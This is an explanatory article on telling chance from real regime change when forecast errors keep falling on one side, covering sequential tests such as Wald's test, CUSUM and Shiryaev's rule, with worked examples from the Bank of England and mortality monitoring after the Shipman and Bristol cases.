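# When repeated forecast errors in one direction mean that the world has changed

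## Four reasons why errors fall on one side

Every forecast assumes that the future will in some respect resemble the past. Forecasts are always somewhat wrong, and in ordinary times they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Occasionally, though, a model starts to miss repeatedly in one direction. The process behind the outcomes may then have changed permanently, or the run of errors may just be temporary. Central banks and factory inspectors have worked for decades on telling these cases apart. People who forecast AI progress now have the same problem, usually with very few errors to learn from.

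A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would be 3.4 percent at the end of 2022. It reached 9.2 percent, so the error was +5.8 percentage points. The economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry recount this case in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*

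Whether an error is unusual depends on how far the model usually misses. The common measure of this is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an error and the average error. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. Dividing an error by the standard deviation gives a standardised error. A standardised error of +1 is ordinary, and one of +3 is rare. We take the usual average and standard deviation from the baseline, which is the behaviour of the errors before any change. A regime change, which economists mostly call a "structural break", is a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes. The change-point is the moment when it happens.

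### Eight errors, all positive

In an invented example, a model's last eight standardised errors are +0.8, +1.3, +0.4, +1.6, +0.9, +1.1, +0.3 and +1.4. None of them is alarming alone, since even an error of 1.6 or more in either direction occurs about one time in nine.

The simplest test is to count the signs of the errors. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the errors are independent, the probability that the seven later errors all match the sign of the first is (1/2)⁷, or 1/128 (just under 0.8 percent).

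A test of the mean also uses the sizes of the errors. Unrelated errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of n standardised errors has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.354 for eight errors. The eight errors average 0.975, which is 0.975/0.354 = 2.76 of these standard deviations above zero, written z = 2.76. If the model is sound and the errors are due only to chance, the probability of an average at least this high, called the p-value or p, is about 0.003.

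The three-in-a-thousand calculation assumes both that the model is sound and that its errors are unrelated to one another. Such a small probability is evidence against the two assumptions together, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

### The four explanations

One reason is chance, the one the two tests address. A sound model will sometimes miss on the same side eight times in a row, just as a fair coin will sometimes land heads eight times in a row. In that case, the errors before the run are split about evenly between positive and negative, and the ninth error still has a probability of one half of being positive.

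Successive errors may also be correlated, which is called autocorrelation. One long strike can push several outcomes in a row the same way, and overlapping forecasts have a similar effect. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, makes five-year productivity forecasts twice a year, so consecutive forecasts overlap by four and a half years, and a surprise in that period affects both errors. Autocorrelation leaves the forecasts unbiased in the long run, as OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* explains, though a better model would have used the pattern left in the errors. If autocorrelation explains the run, the earlier record should also contain long runs, some positive and some negative. The next few errors will probably be positive, then shrink, and a negative run will eventually follow.

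The model may have been biased from the start. In that case the earlier errors also average above zero, and the next ones will too. The textbook section *Residual diagnostics* gives an easy remedy, which is to add *m* to every forecast if the errors average *m*. People can overlook the bias partly because they check a model on the data they fitted it to. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, point out that under the most common fitting method, ordinary least squares, the errors on the old data average zero by construction. A zero average on that data is therefore no evidence about the forecasts. Errors on the fitted data also tend to be smaller than real forecast errors, so an analyst who uses them to estimate the usual spread will make every later standardised error look too big.

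If the world has changed, the errors centre on zero before some change-point and away from zero after it. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019) observe in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, a study of the Bank of England's forecasts, that such breaks are often subtle and become visible only as errors accumulate in one direction. The errors then stay mostly positive until someone revises the model, the model catches up by itself, or the world changes back. How plausible this explanation is also depends on the prior rate of change, which is how often such changes happen.

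We can use new errors to check fairly quickly whether a run of positive errors is due to chance. The probability that the next four errors are all positive is 1/16 if only chance is involved, and about 1/2 if the errors now centre on +1. New errors don't help us distinguish a model that was always biased from a world that has changed, because both keep producing positive errors. We need earlier errors for that, and the answer can depend on which ones we include.

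Chiu and colleagues found that the choice of baseline determined whether the Bank's "nowcasts" of GDP growth, its estimates for the quarter in progress, seemed to have developed a new bias. From 2012 to 2016 the errors averaged +0.148 percentage points, meaning the nowcasts were too low. The average from late 2000 to 2011 was −0.035, which suggests the bias was new. Without the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009, however, the earlier average was +0.225, which suggests the nowcasts had always been too low and had improved slightly. The full average was near zero only because large negative errors in the crisis offset a positive bias in the other years. Their test found both differences significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they set the test's false-alarm rate near 40 percent for this series, judging a missed break to be as bad as a false alarm. The baseline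 without the crisis seems more believable, and Chiu and colleagues write that the recent errors are not particularly troublesome when compared with it.

### Why the two figures overstate the case

The 1/128 and the 0.003 are right for an analyst who decided beforehand on a starting date, waited for exactly eight errors and tested once. Hardly anybody works like that. The analyst in the example looked after every error, and saw this:

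| Error | Running total | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| +1.3 | 2.1 | 1.48 | 0.07 |
| +0.4 | 2.5 | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| +1.6 | 4.1 | 2.05 | 0.02 |
| +0.9 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| +1.1 | 6.1 | 2.49 | 0.006 |
| +0.3 | 6.4 | 2.42 | 0.008 |
| +1.4 | 7.8 | 2.76 | 0.003 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the alarm would have gone off at the fourth error. Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites calculations that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. They showed that when there is no real effect, testing at the 5 percent level produces a false alarm 14.2 percent of the time with five looks, 37.4 percent with a hundred and 53 percent with a thousand. For ten looks, the statistician Klim McPherson got nearly 20 percent and worked out that a threshold of 1.07 percent at each look would bring the overall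 rate back to 5 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Looking eight times is a fault, but the example's conclusion still holds after that correction. Even if one counts averages this far from zero on either side, which doubles p to about 0.6 percent, the result stays under 1.07 percent. The problem is worse for an analyst who plans to keep looking indefinitely, who needs a rule designed for that, such as CUSUM, which adds up errors and gives an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

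Choosing the start of the run afterwards distorts the probability more. The run begins at +0.8 because somebody looked back and saw that the positive errors began there. Cook (2012), in *Probability of long runs*, gives a rule of thumb that the longest run of heads in 200 fair coin tosses will be about 7, give or take 3, so eight positive errors in a row somewhere in a record of 200 are unremarkable. If runs of either sign count, 200 independent errors contain a run of eight or more about 54 percent of the time. Even 40 errors, or ten years of quarterly forecasts, contain one about one time in eight, which is far more often than the 1/128 calculated for eight errors chosen in advance.

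The test of the mean has the same problem. For a break at a date fixed in advance, a shift in one average is significant at the 1 percent level when z passes 2.58 in either direction. An analyst who tries every date in the middle 70 percent of the record and keeps the most striking one needs a z of about 3.5 for the same significance, according to the critical values in Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*. The eight errors give a z of 2.76, which passes the first threshold but not the second. This comparison is rough, because the second threshold applies to long records with the break well inside them. Even the second threshold can be too low. Hansen tested for a break at an unknown date in a forecasting model of US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and got p = 0.008. Hansen then simulated data with no break, keeping the model's real inputs, and about one simulation in ten gave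 a result at least as striking as the original (p = 0.106).

Anyone who can wait can easily avoid this problem by fixing the starting point now and testing only later errors.

The remaining assumption is that the errors are independent. Chiu and colleagues found that the Bank's errors usually depend on earlier ones, so each new error adds less information than an independent one would, and eight may carry no more information than three or four independent errors. Factory inspectors have long faced the same problem, as they commonly treat eight measurements in a row on one side of the centre line as a reason to examine the machine. SAS's software manual *The SHEWHART Procedure* cites the statistician Lloyd Nelson's warning that the false-alarm probabilities for such rules assume independent, bell-shaped data, and his advice to treat the rules as "simply practical rules for action". The eight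 errors are likewise a good reason to investigate, but 0.003 is not the probability that the model is fine.

### Jumps, slopes and spreads

A change in the world can shift the level of the outcomes or their slope, and the two produce different patterns of error. If the level jumps by one standard deviation and nobody updates the model, the errors scatter around +1 from then on. If the slope changes, so that the outcomes move a further 0.2 standard deviations from the forecast line each period, the errors start near zero and grow. UK productivity changed slope after the financial crisis, and the Office for Budget Responsibility kept forecasting the old growth rate long after productivity had stopped growing that fast. The bend around 2011 is now obvious on a chart, but it was unclear at the time, according to Castle and Hendry's Economics Observatory article.

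In the example, the first four errors average 1.03 and the last four average 0.93, which looks more like a jump than a change in slope. But eight errors are too few to be sure. Averages of four are so noisy that even if the slope had changed by 0.2 per period, the last four errors would average no higher than the first four about one time in eight.

Whether errors stay on one side after a change also depends partly on how the model uses past data. A model that starts each forecast from the latest outcome and adds the old growth rate makes one big error when the level jumps, and then recovers. If the slope changes instead, the same model makes a steady run of errors of about equal size, as a model that doesn't update would after a jump. *SynForecast* (2026) tested several forecasting methods on artificial monthly series with one sudden jump. A neural network that used only the last 18 months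 of data forecast much worse when the jump fell inside that window, but an older jump hardly affected it. A smoothing method that fits the whole history had largely adjusted to a jump only six months old.

People are quick to see changes in the slope of a trend. Many observers thought global warming had slowed around 1998, and then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record in most data sets. A steady upward trend will also produce strings of records, and Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, caution against reading much into this one by itself. Davies (2017), in *Global temperature hiatus claims 'based on statistical errors'*, reports that their analysis found no statistical support for the slowdown either.

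A run of errors with the same sign cannot reveal a change in their spread. When the spread grows, the misses get larger on both sides and the signs stay as mixed as before. The evidence for a break in Hansen's forecasting model of US GDP faded under simulation, but the variance of its errors (the square of the standard deviation) fell from 14.8 to 4.9 after 1983, and the break in variance held up in the simulations. Detecting such changes requires looking at squared errors. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) notes that a change in variance alone can make a model's forecasts break down when accuracy is measured by squared errors.

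An increase in the spread of errors can be mistaken for a shift in direction, because each error is standardised by dividing it by the usual spread. If the model's usual misses have doubled and nobody has noticed, every standardised error is twice as large as it should be. The z of 2.76 should then be 1.38, with p around 0.08. The count of signs is unaffected, since halving an error doesn't change its sign. In the example the spread has, if anything, shrunk. The eight errors have a standard deviation of about 0.47 around their own average, where 1 would be usual. Independent errors with the usual spread would bunch this tightly less than 2 percent of the time. In a real record that would suggest that the baseline came from years with larger errors, or that the errors are correlated.

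### A changed instrument

The outcome in "outcome minus forecast" is a reported value, which includes any measurement error. If a thermometer begins to read half a degree high, every later error rises by half a degree, and no test on the errors alone can distinguish this from a real warming of half a degree. Similarly, slow drift in an instrument can look like a change of slope.

Survey questions and rules for filling gaps in data are instruments too. The first official figures for UK output come out before all firms have reported, and statisticians fill in the missing figures using rules based on past patterns. After a real shift those rules also go wrong, so measurement error appears just when forecasters most need good data. The Economics Observatory article lists a badly measured starting value among the few things that make forecasts fail outright, and groups it with shifts in the mean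 because both affect the model in the same way. Telling measurement error from a real shift takes evidence beyond the forecast errors, such as data from a period when the old and new instruments ran side by side.

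## Theory of alarms with a fixed rate of false alarms

Anyone who checks a sound model after every error will sooner or later get a false alarm. Statisticians who design monitoring rules therefore decide how often false alarms may happen, then look for the rule that detects real changes soonest. The best-known such rule, CUSUM, grew out of a test that Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to judge munitions without testing more of them than necessary.

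### Wald's test

Wald's test compares two precise claims, such as that standardised errors centre on 0 and that they centre on +1. After each error, the analyst calculates how probable all the errors so far would be under each claim, then divides the second probability by the first to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means that the errors would be ten times as probable if they centred on +1 as if they centred on 0.

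After each observation in Wald's test, the analyst declares a change, declares no change or waits for another observation (Lauritzen, 2004, *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). The analyst sets the thresholds by choosing two probabilities in advance: α, the probability of declaring a change when there is none, and β, the probability of declaring no change when there is one. The analyst declares a change when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises above about ln((1−β)/α), and no change when it falls below about ln(β/(1−α)). If α and β are both 5 percent, the forecast errors must be 19 times more probable under one claim than under the other before the analyst decides. No other sequential test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average. For a shift of one standard deviation, Wald's test needs roughly half of the 11 observations that a fixed-length test would need.

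For bell-shaped errors, the arithmetic is simple. If the second claim is that the errors centre on δ, an error e adds this amount to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

e²/2 − (e − δ)²/2 = δ(e − δ/2)

An error is more probable under whichever centre is nearer, 0 or δ, so an error above the halfway point δ/2 is evidence for the change and an error below it is evidence against. The factor δ in front is the same for every error, so the analyst can drop it and divide the thresholds by δ instead. Lecture notes from LTCC, which teaches mathematics to doctoral students in London, give the test in this form. The analyst subtracts an allowance k = δ/2 from each error and adds up what is left.

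### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Wald's test assumes that one of the two claims holds from the first observation to the last. Forecasters usually worry instead that a model that has worked well for years will stop working. The running sum is slow to detect such a change because it falls by an average of 0.5 per error (with k = 0.5) while the model is sound. After 100 such errors, it stands near −50. If the errors then begin to centre on +1, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 per error and needs about 100 more errors to get back to zero.

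In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page solved this by not letting the sum fall below zero:

S = max(0, S + error − k)

The analyst starts with S at 0, updates it after each error and raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold h. This amounts to running Wald's test repeatedly. Whenever the evidence favours "no change", the analyst discards it and starts a new test with the next error.

Equivalently, S is the largest total that can be reached by adding up (error − k) from any starting point to the present, or zero if every such total is negative. CUSUM thus accounts for the search for a starting point, a search that distorted the simple tests of the eight errors. The last time S was zero also gives an estimate of when the change happened.

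The table shows the rule applied to those eight errors, with k = 0.5. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which equals e^S here because the sum never restarted.

| Error | Error − 0.5 | S | Likelihood ratio, +1 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| +1.3 | +0.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| +0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| +1.6 | +1.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| +0.9 | +0.4 | 2.5 | 12 |
| +1.1 | +0.6 | 3.1 | 22 |
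| +0.3 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 18 |
| +1.4 | +0.9 | 3.8 | 45 |

With the common threshold of h = 4, there is no alarm yet, but a ninth error above +0.7 would trigger one. Wald's test with 5 percent error rates, started at the first of these errors, would have signaled a change at the sixth, when the likelihood ratio passed 19. The naive test, repeated after every error, gave an alarm at the fourth.

The naive test gave p of about 0.003 for all eight errors, yet CUSUM is still below its threshold. These results are compatible because the naive test assumes that the eight errors were chosen in advance, while CUSUM is checked after every error and the run can start anywhere. If an analyst cut a long record from a sound model into separate blocks of eight and tested each block once, a block this extreme would turn up about once in 340 blocks, or once in some 2,750 errors. With CUSUM, a sound model's sum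 reaches 3.8 about once in every 270 errors, so the same eight errors are about ten times less surprising.

### Run lengths and delays

The usual way to choose h is by the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm. SAS publishes tables of these figures for its CUSUM software, with separate tables for one-sided and two-sided monitoring. In one-sided monitoring the analyst keeps one sum and looks only for a shift upwards. In two-sided monitoring the analyst also keeps a second sum for shifts downwards. With k = 0.5, the average numbers of errors before an alarm are:

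| Errors centre on | h = 4, one-sided | h = 4, two-sided | h = 5, one-sided | h = 5, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 335 | 168 | 931 | 465 |
| +0.25 | 77 | 74 | 142 | 139 |
| +0.5 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| +1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| +2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Watching for errors in both directions halves the average time to a false alarm and hardly affects the delay in detecting a real shift. One-sided and two-sided figures are easy to confuse. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, for example, gives an average run length of 465 for h = 5, which is the two-sided figure. Someone who watches only for positive errors and uses it will think false alarms are twice as common as they are. The opposite mistake is more serious: someone who watches both sides but uses the one-sided figure will think false alarms are half as common as they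 are. Anyone who would have been just as alarmed by eight negative errors as by eight positive ones is watching both sides and needs the two-sided figure.

For a forecaster with one error per quarter, one-sided monitoring with h = 4 gives a false alarm about once in 84 years on average. It takes about two years to catch a shift of one standard deviation, and almost seven to catch a shift of half that size. False alarms come at nearly random times, so there is still about a 10 percent chance of one in the first ten years.

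The table gives the delays for a sum that is at zero when the shift happens. This is the worst case, because a sum at 2 is already halfway to the alarm threshold.

### The shortest possible delay

Whether any rule is better than CUSUM depends on how "better" is defined. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) surveys four definitions of the best rule. Some require a prior probability distribution for the time of the change. The minimax approach needs no prior and compares rules by their worst-case performance.

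The mathematician Gary Lorden introduced the minimax criterion in his 1971 paper *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. A rule's score is its worst average delay across all possible change-points and all possible sequences of errors before the change. The best rule is the one with the lowest score among all rules whose average run length is at least a chosen number A. The paper's main result is that, when A is very large, no rule can score much lower than ln(A)/I, where I is the information per observation, and that CUSUM achieves this score.

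*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that CUSUM is the best rule by Lorden's criterion at every run length, not only very long ones. The proof requires errors that are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another after it. *Optimality of the CUSUM procedure in continuous time* (Moustakides, 2004) and *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extend the result to processes observed continuously, but neither helps a forecaster whose errors depend on one another.

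Lorden's formula can be understood through Wald's likelihood ratio. If nothing has changed, the ratio has roughly a one-in-R chance of reaching R. To keep false alarms down to one in A observations, the analyst must therefore wait until the ratio reaches about A, which means its logarithm reaches about ln(A). The information per observation is the average amount that each forecast error after the change adds to that logarithm, so the delay is about ln(A) divided by the information per observation.

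For bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average step is δ²/2. A shift of 1 gives 0.5 per error, and a shift of 0.5 gives only 0.125. With an average run length of 335, ln(335) is 5.8, so the formula gives these delays:

- for a shift of 1 standard deviation, 5.8/0.5, or about 12 errors;
- for a shift of 0.5, 5.8/0.125, or about 47 errors.

As a rough guide, halving the shift quadruples the delay, because the step depends on the square of the shift. The increase is smaller at ordinary run lengths. The exact delay for a shift of 1 is 8.4 errors. To catch a shift of 0.5, an analyst should set k to 0.25, and then needs a threshold of about 6.5 for the same average run length. SAS's figures put the delay at about 23 errors, so halving the shift multiplies the delay by 2.7. (One entry that this estimate relies on, 350.80 for h = 6, looks like a misprint, because an equivalent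 case in the table has the value 250.80.) The ratio approaches four slowly as the average run length grows, and is still only about 3.5 at an average run length of a million.

Because of the logarithm, a forecaster can avoid most false alarms with little extra delay. Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only two more forecast errors. Small shifts still take a long time to detect under any rule.

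The choice of k has a modest effect on how quickly a chart detects a shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that among charts with the same average run length, the one with k equal to half the shift has the shortest delay for that shift, and that a small k makes the chart slower to detect large shifts. With an average run length of 335, a chart with k = 0.25 detects a shift of 0.5 after about 23 errors and a shift of 2 after about 4.4, while a chart with k = 0.5 takes 26.7 and 3.3 errors. An analyst who doesn't know how large the shift will be therefore loses little by using the common default of k = 0.5.

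### Limiting the chance of ever giving a false alarm

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough without a change. A factory can tolerate this because an inspector can check the machine and start again. It is a bigger problem for a finance ministry or a central bank, which may rebuild its forecasting model after an alarm and would like to be able to say that it probably had good reason to.

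Ordinary tests for a structural break assume that there is no break in roughly the last 5 to 15 percent of the data, which is the part that a forecaster cares about most (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2011, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*). Their designers also didn't intend them for repeated use. In 1996 the economists Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed a kind of test that can be repeated as data arrive. The analyst estimates the baseline from a stable stretch of past data and then tests after every new observation. The thresholds keep the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, over the whole monitoring period.

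If nothing has changed, the running total of n errors, with no allowance and no restarts, is typically about √n away from zero. A boundary that rises slightly faster than √n can keep the chance that the total ever crosses it below 5 percent. A fixed threshold or a fixed multiple of √n can't do this, because the total will eventually cross either one.

One such boundary, for errors with a known baseline, is √((n + 40)(6 + ln((n + 40)/40))), where 40 is a tuning constant. After eight errors it stands at 17, far above the 7.8 that the eight errors add up to. The more interesting question is what happens when the change comes late. If the errors centre on zero until the change and on +1 afterwards, the total typically crosses the boundary after this many more errors:

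| Sound errors before the change | Further errors before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 104 |

One-sided CUSUM with h = 4 takes an average of 8.4 errors or fewer to detect the change in all three cases. The boundary has to keep rising because the total chance of a false alarm is fixed at 5 percent over an unlimited future, so a late change has to overcome all of the boundary's rise up to that point. CUSUM avoids this by allowing false alarms to continue at a steady rate.

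Some tests compare the average of the baseline with the average of all later errors. Dette and Gösmann (2018) discuss these tests in *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection*. They have a similar weakness. If 200 errors averaging zero come before the change and eight averaging +1 come after it, the average of all 208 is only 0.04. Other researchers have addressed this by comparing the baseline with only the latest errors, trying every possible starting point. For each possible change-point, Dette and Gösmann also add the errors before it to the baseline, then compare the two sides. This helps most when the original baseline is short. They also set an end date for the monitoring, so that the allowance for false alarms covers a limited period. In many of their simulations, their test outperformed both alternatives.

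An end date seems sensible for a model that someone will review in five years anyway. If a system will run indefinitely, I expect most people to prefer CUSUM, unless a single false alarm would have serious consequences.

### When the baseline is an estimate

All the figures for CUSUM so far assume that the analyst knows the usual average and standard deviation of the errors. According to the help page of SigmaXL, a statistics program that runs inside Excel, this is unlikely to be true in practice. The consequences are large when the baseline is short.

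Suppose the analyst estimates the usual average from 16 errors. The estimate will typically be off by about 1/√16, or a quarter of a standard deviation, and the analyst can't know in which direction. If it is too low by that amount, every new error looks a quarter of a standard deviation too high. The sum then behaves exactly as it would after a real shift of +0.25, and according to the table a false alarm comes after 77 errors on average instead of 335. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the average time to a false alarm rises to about 2,000 errors, but the average delay in detecting a real shift of one standard deviation also rises, from 8.4 errors to 13.3.

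Misestimating the standard deviation matters about as much. An estimate from 16 forecast errors is typically off by nearly a fifth. If it is 20 percent too low, the average run length drops from 335 to about 90.

The monitoring tests of Chu, Stinchcombe and White allow for an estimated baseline, but their guarantee is exact only in the limit as the baseline sample grows to infinity. Dette and Gösmann's test has the same limitation. Most researchers fix the rate of false alarms for one particular baseline and try to shorten the delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the delay for one particular change and tries to make false alarms as rare as possible. This is useful if the analyst knows the dangerous situation better than the normal one.

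Dependence between errors also shortens the time to a false alarm. A forecaster with a dozen past errors, some of them related, should use the average run length of 335 only to identify the setting h = 4, not to predict how long a false alarm will take to occur.

### Harold Shipman and the Bristol heart unit

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. Most of the victims were elderly, and he signed the death certificates himself. After his conviction, statisticians asked how early someone could have noticed that too many of his patients were dying.

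Deaths are counts, so the arithmetic differs slightly from that for forecast errors. If the test compares the expected death rate with double that rate, each actual death adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each expected death subtracts 1. The sum rises when deaths exceed 1.44 times the expected number. This figure has the same role as k and lies between the normal rate of 1 and the doubled rate of 2.

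In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied Wald's test retrospectively to deaths from 1979 to 1997 among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. Even in a case this extreme, with reasonable thresholds, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which data they used and whom they compared him with.

The alarm would have come early even with a much stricter threshold, at least in the most telling data. In 1985, the sum for women over 64 who died at home or at Shipman's practice would have passed the threshold for error rates of one in a million. If a doctor's death rate has exactly doubled, it takes about 36 excess deaths to reach that threshold, compared with 12 for error rates of 1 percent. Shipman killed his 65th known victim in January 1986 and at least 150 more people after that.

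Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) stress in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was detectable at the end of 1985 only in theory, because nobody had the necessary data on individual doctors. They also raise the problem of false alarms when many doctors are monitored, which a study of one known murderer cannot address. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If each had a CUSUM chart with one observation a year and an average run length of 335, there would be about 80 false alarms every year.

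A team at Imperial College London tried the method on 1,009 doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. *Following Shipman* (2003), the team's article in the *Lancet*, puts the number at 33, so the number flagged depends heavily on how one sets up the charts. A witness document published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into deaths at a hospital, points out that the alarm alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Somebody would still have had to find out why his death rate was unusual.

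In the early 1990s, about 10 more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected, an excess that Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman* converts to 1.7 standard deviations. With yearly data and h = 4, a shift of that size takes about four years to detect, during which about 40 more patients than expected would have died. By 1998 the yearly excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations, and a single year of data would have been enough to trigger the alarm.

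Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran the same test on the heart unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many infants had died after surgery. Spiegelhalter (1999) had already reviewed the unit's records from 1984 to March 1995 for the public inquiry. The retrospective test could have given an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, several years before those records end. As a check, the researchers also tested a London team that performed heart surgery on adults, and found no significant departure from the expected death rate.

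The Bristol work led to a permanent system. Since 2007, Imperial College has run monthly CUSUM charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures at English hospitals, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. One of its early alerts helped start the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, of which the college sent 654 to hospitals. The college sent its letters 13 to 22 weeks after the sum crossed its threshold. Tables of detection delays do not include this additional wait.

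## Theory of weighing errors against how often the world changes

The eight errors bring the CUSUM to 3.8 no matter how often the process tends to change. But eight positive errors are more likely to mean a change in a process that breaks down every few years than in one that has been stable for a century. In *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963), Albert Shiryaev showed how to take this into account. His rule calculates the probability that a change has happened and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If a change has the same chance of arriving in every period, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm detects the change with a shorter average delay.

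### Updating the odds

Shiryaev's rule needs a prior rate of change, ρ, which is the probability that the change happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. The analyst tracks the odds of a change, meaning the probability that it has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't. Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3/4.

Each period, the odds rise a little because a change may just have arrived. The analyst then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the new error:

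new odds = (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio

For a shift of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio is e^(error − 0.5), as in Wald's test. Suppose the prior rate ρ is 1/50 and the odds that the shift has happened start at zero. Before the first error, the odds rise to 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The error of +0.8 multiplies them by 1.35, to 0.0275, a probability of 2.7 percent. Before the second error, they rise to (0.0275 + 0.02)/0.98, or 0.0485. The error of +1.3 multiplies them by 2.23, to 0.108, a probability of 9.7 percent. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for two other prior rates.

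| Error | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a change, ρ = 1/500 | ρ = 1/50 | ρ = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 1.35 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 13% |
| +1.3 | 2.23 | 1.0% | 9.7% | 38% |
| +0.4 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 11% | 42% |
| +1.6 | 3.00 | 3.9% | 30% | 73% |
| +0.9 | 1.49 | 5.9% | 40% | 82% |
| +1.1 | 1.82 | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| +0.3 | 0.82 | 9.0% | 52% | 90% |
| +1.4 | 2.46 | 20% | 74% | 96% |

The final probabilities differ mainly because the analysts started from different beliefs. Before any data, the chance of a change within eight periods is 1.6 percent at the lowest rate, 15 percent at the middle one and 57 percent at the highest. The errors multiply the odds by 15, 16 and 19, so the three analysts nearly agree about the strength of the evidence. These factors are smaller than the 45 from CUSUM because 45 is the likelihood ratio for the best starting point, while Shiryaev's rule averages over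 all possible starting points.

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a rate can add up the likelihood ratios for the eight possible starting points, which gives 123. Statisticians call this sum the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. When the rate is low, multiplying the sum by the rate gives roughly the odds of a change, so readers can use their own rate. With these eight errors, a change is more likely than not if the rate is above about 1 in 130.

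Starting the odds at zero assumes that no change happened before the first of the eight errors. If a long series of errors close to zero came before them, the odds would start slightly above zero, and the final probabilities would be 28, 82 and 98 percent. Correlation between the errors matters more. If it halves the logarithm of each error's likelihood ratio, the 74 percent probability falls to 38 percent. Like the simpler tests, the calculation can't distinguish a recent change from a bias that was always there.

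### What the threshold should be

The right threshold depends on the loss from a false alarm and the loss from each period of delay. If the analyst raises an alarm now, the expected loss is the probability that nothing has changed times the loss from a false alarm. Waiting risks the loss from another period of delay, but the next forecast error will better inform the decision. The best threshold is the probability of a change at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

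Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation and a prior rate of 1 in 100. The last three columns below show the total loss calculated from their results, with each period of delay counted as 1 and each false alarm as 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Threshold | Probability of a false alarm | Average delay | Cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
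|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.2% | 6.9 | 8.2 | 19.1 | 129 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 67 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 19.1 |

If a false alarm is as bad as 100 periods of delay, the best threshold is around 96 percent. At this prior rate, the eight errors imply a 57 percent probability that the world has changed, so the analyst should keep waiting. If a false alarm is only as bad as 10 periods of delay, 80 percent is the best of the four thresholds, and a lower one may be better.

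Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proves for a broad class of continuously observed processes that a higher penalty for delay leads to earlier alarms, including when the penalty grows faster the longer a change goes unnoticed. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe an example in which the penalty for each further period of delay is a fixed percentage larger than for the one before. The rule with the best worst-case performance is then CUSUM with a small constant added at every step. If the penalty grows by 10 percent per period, the constant is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. For a shift of one standard deviation, this lowers the allowance from 0.5 to about 0.40.

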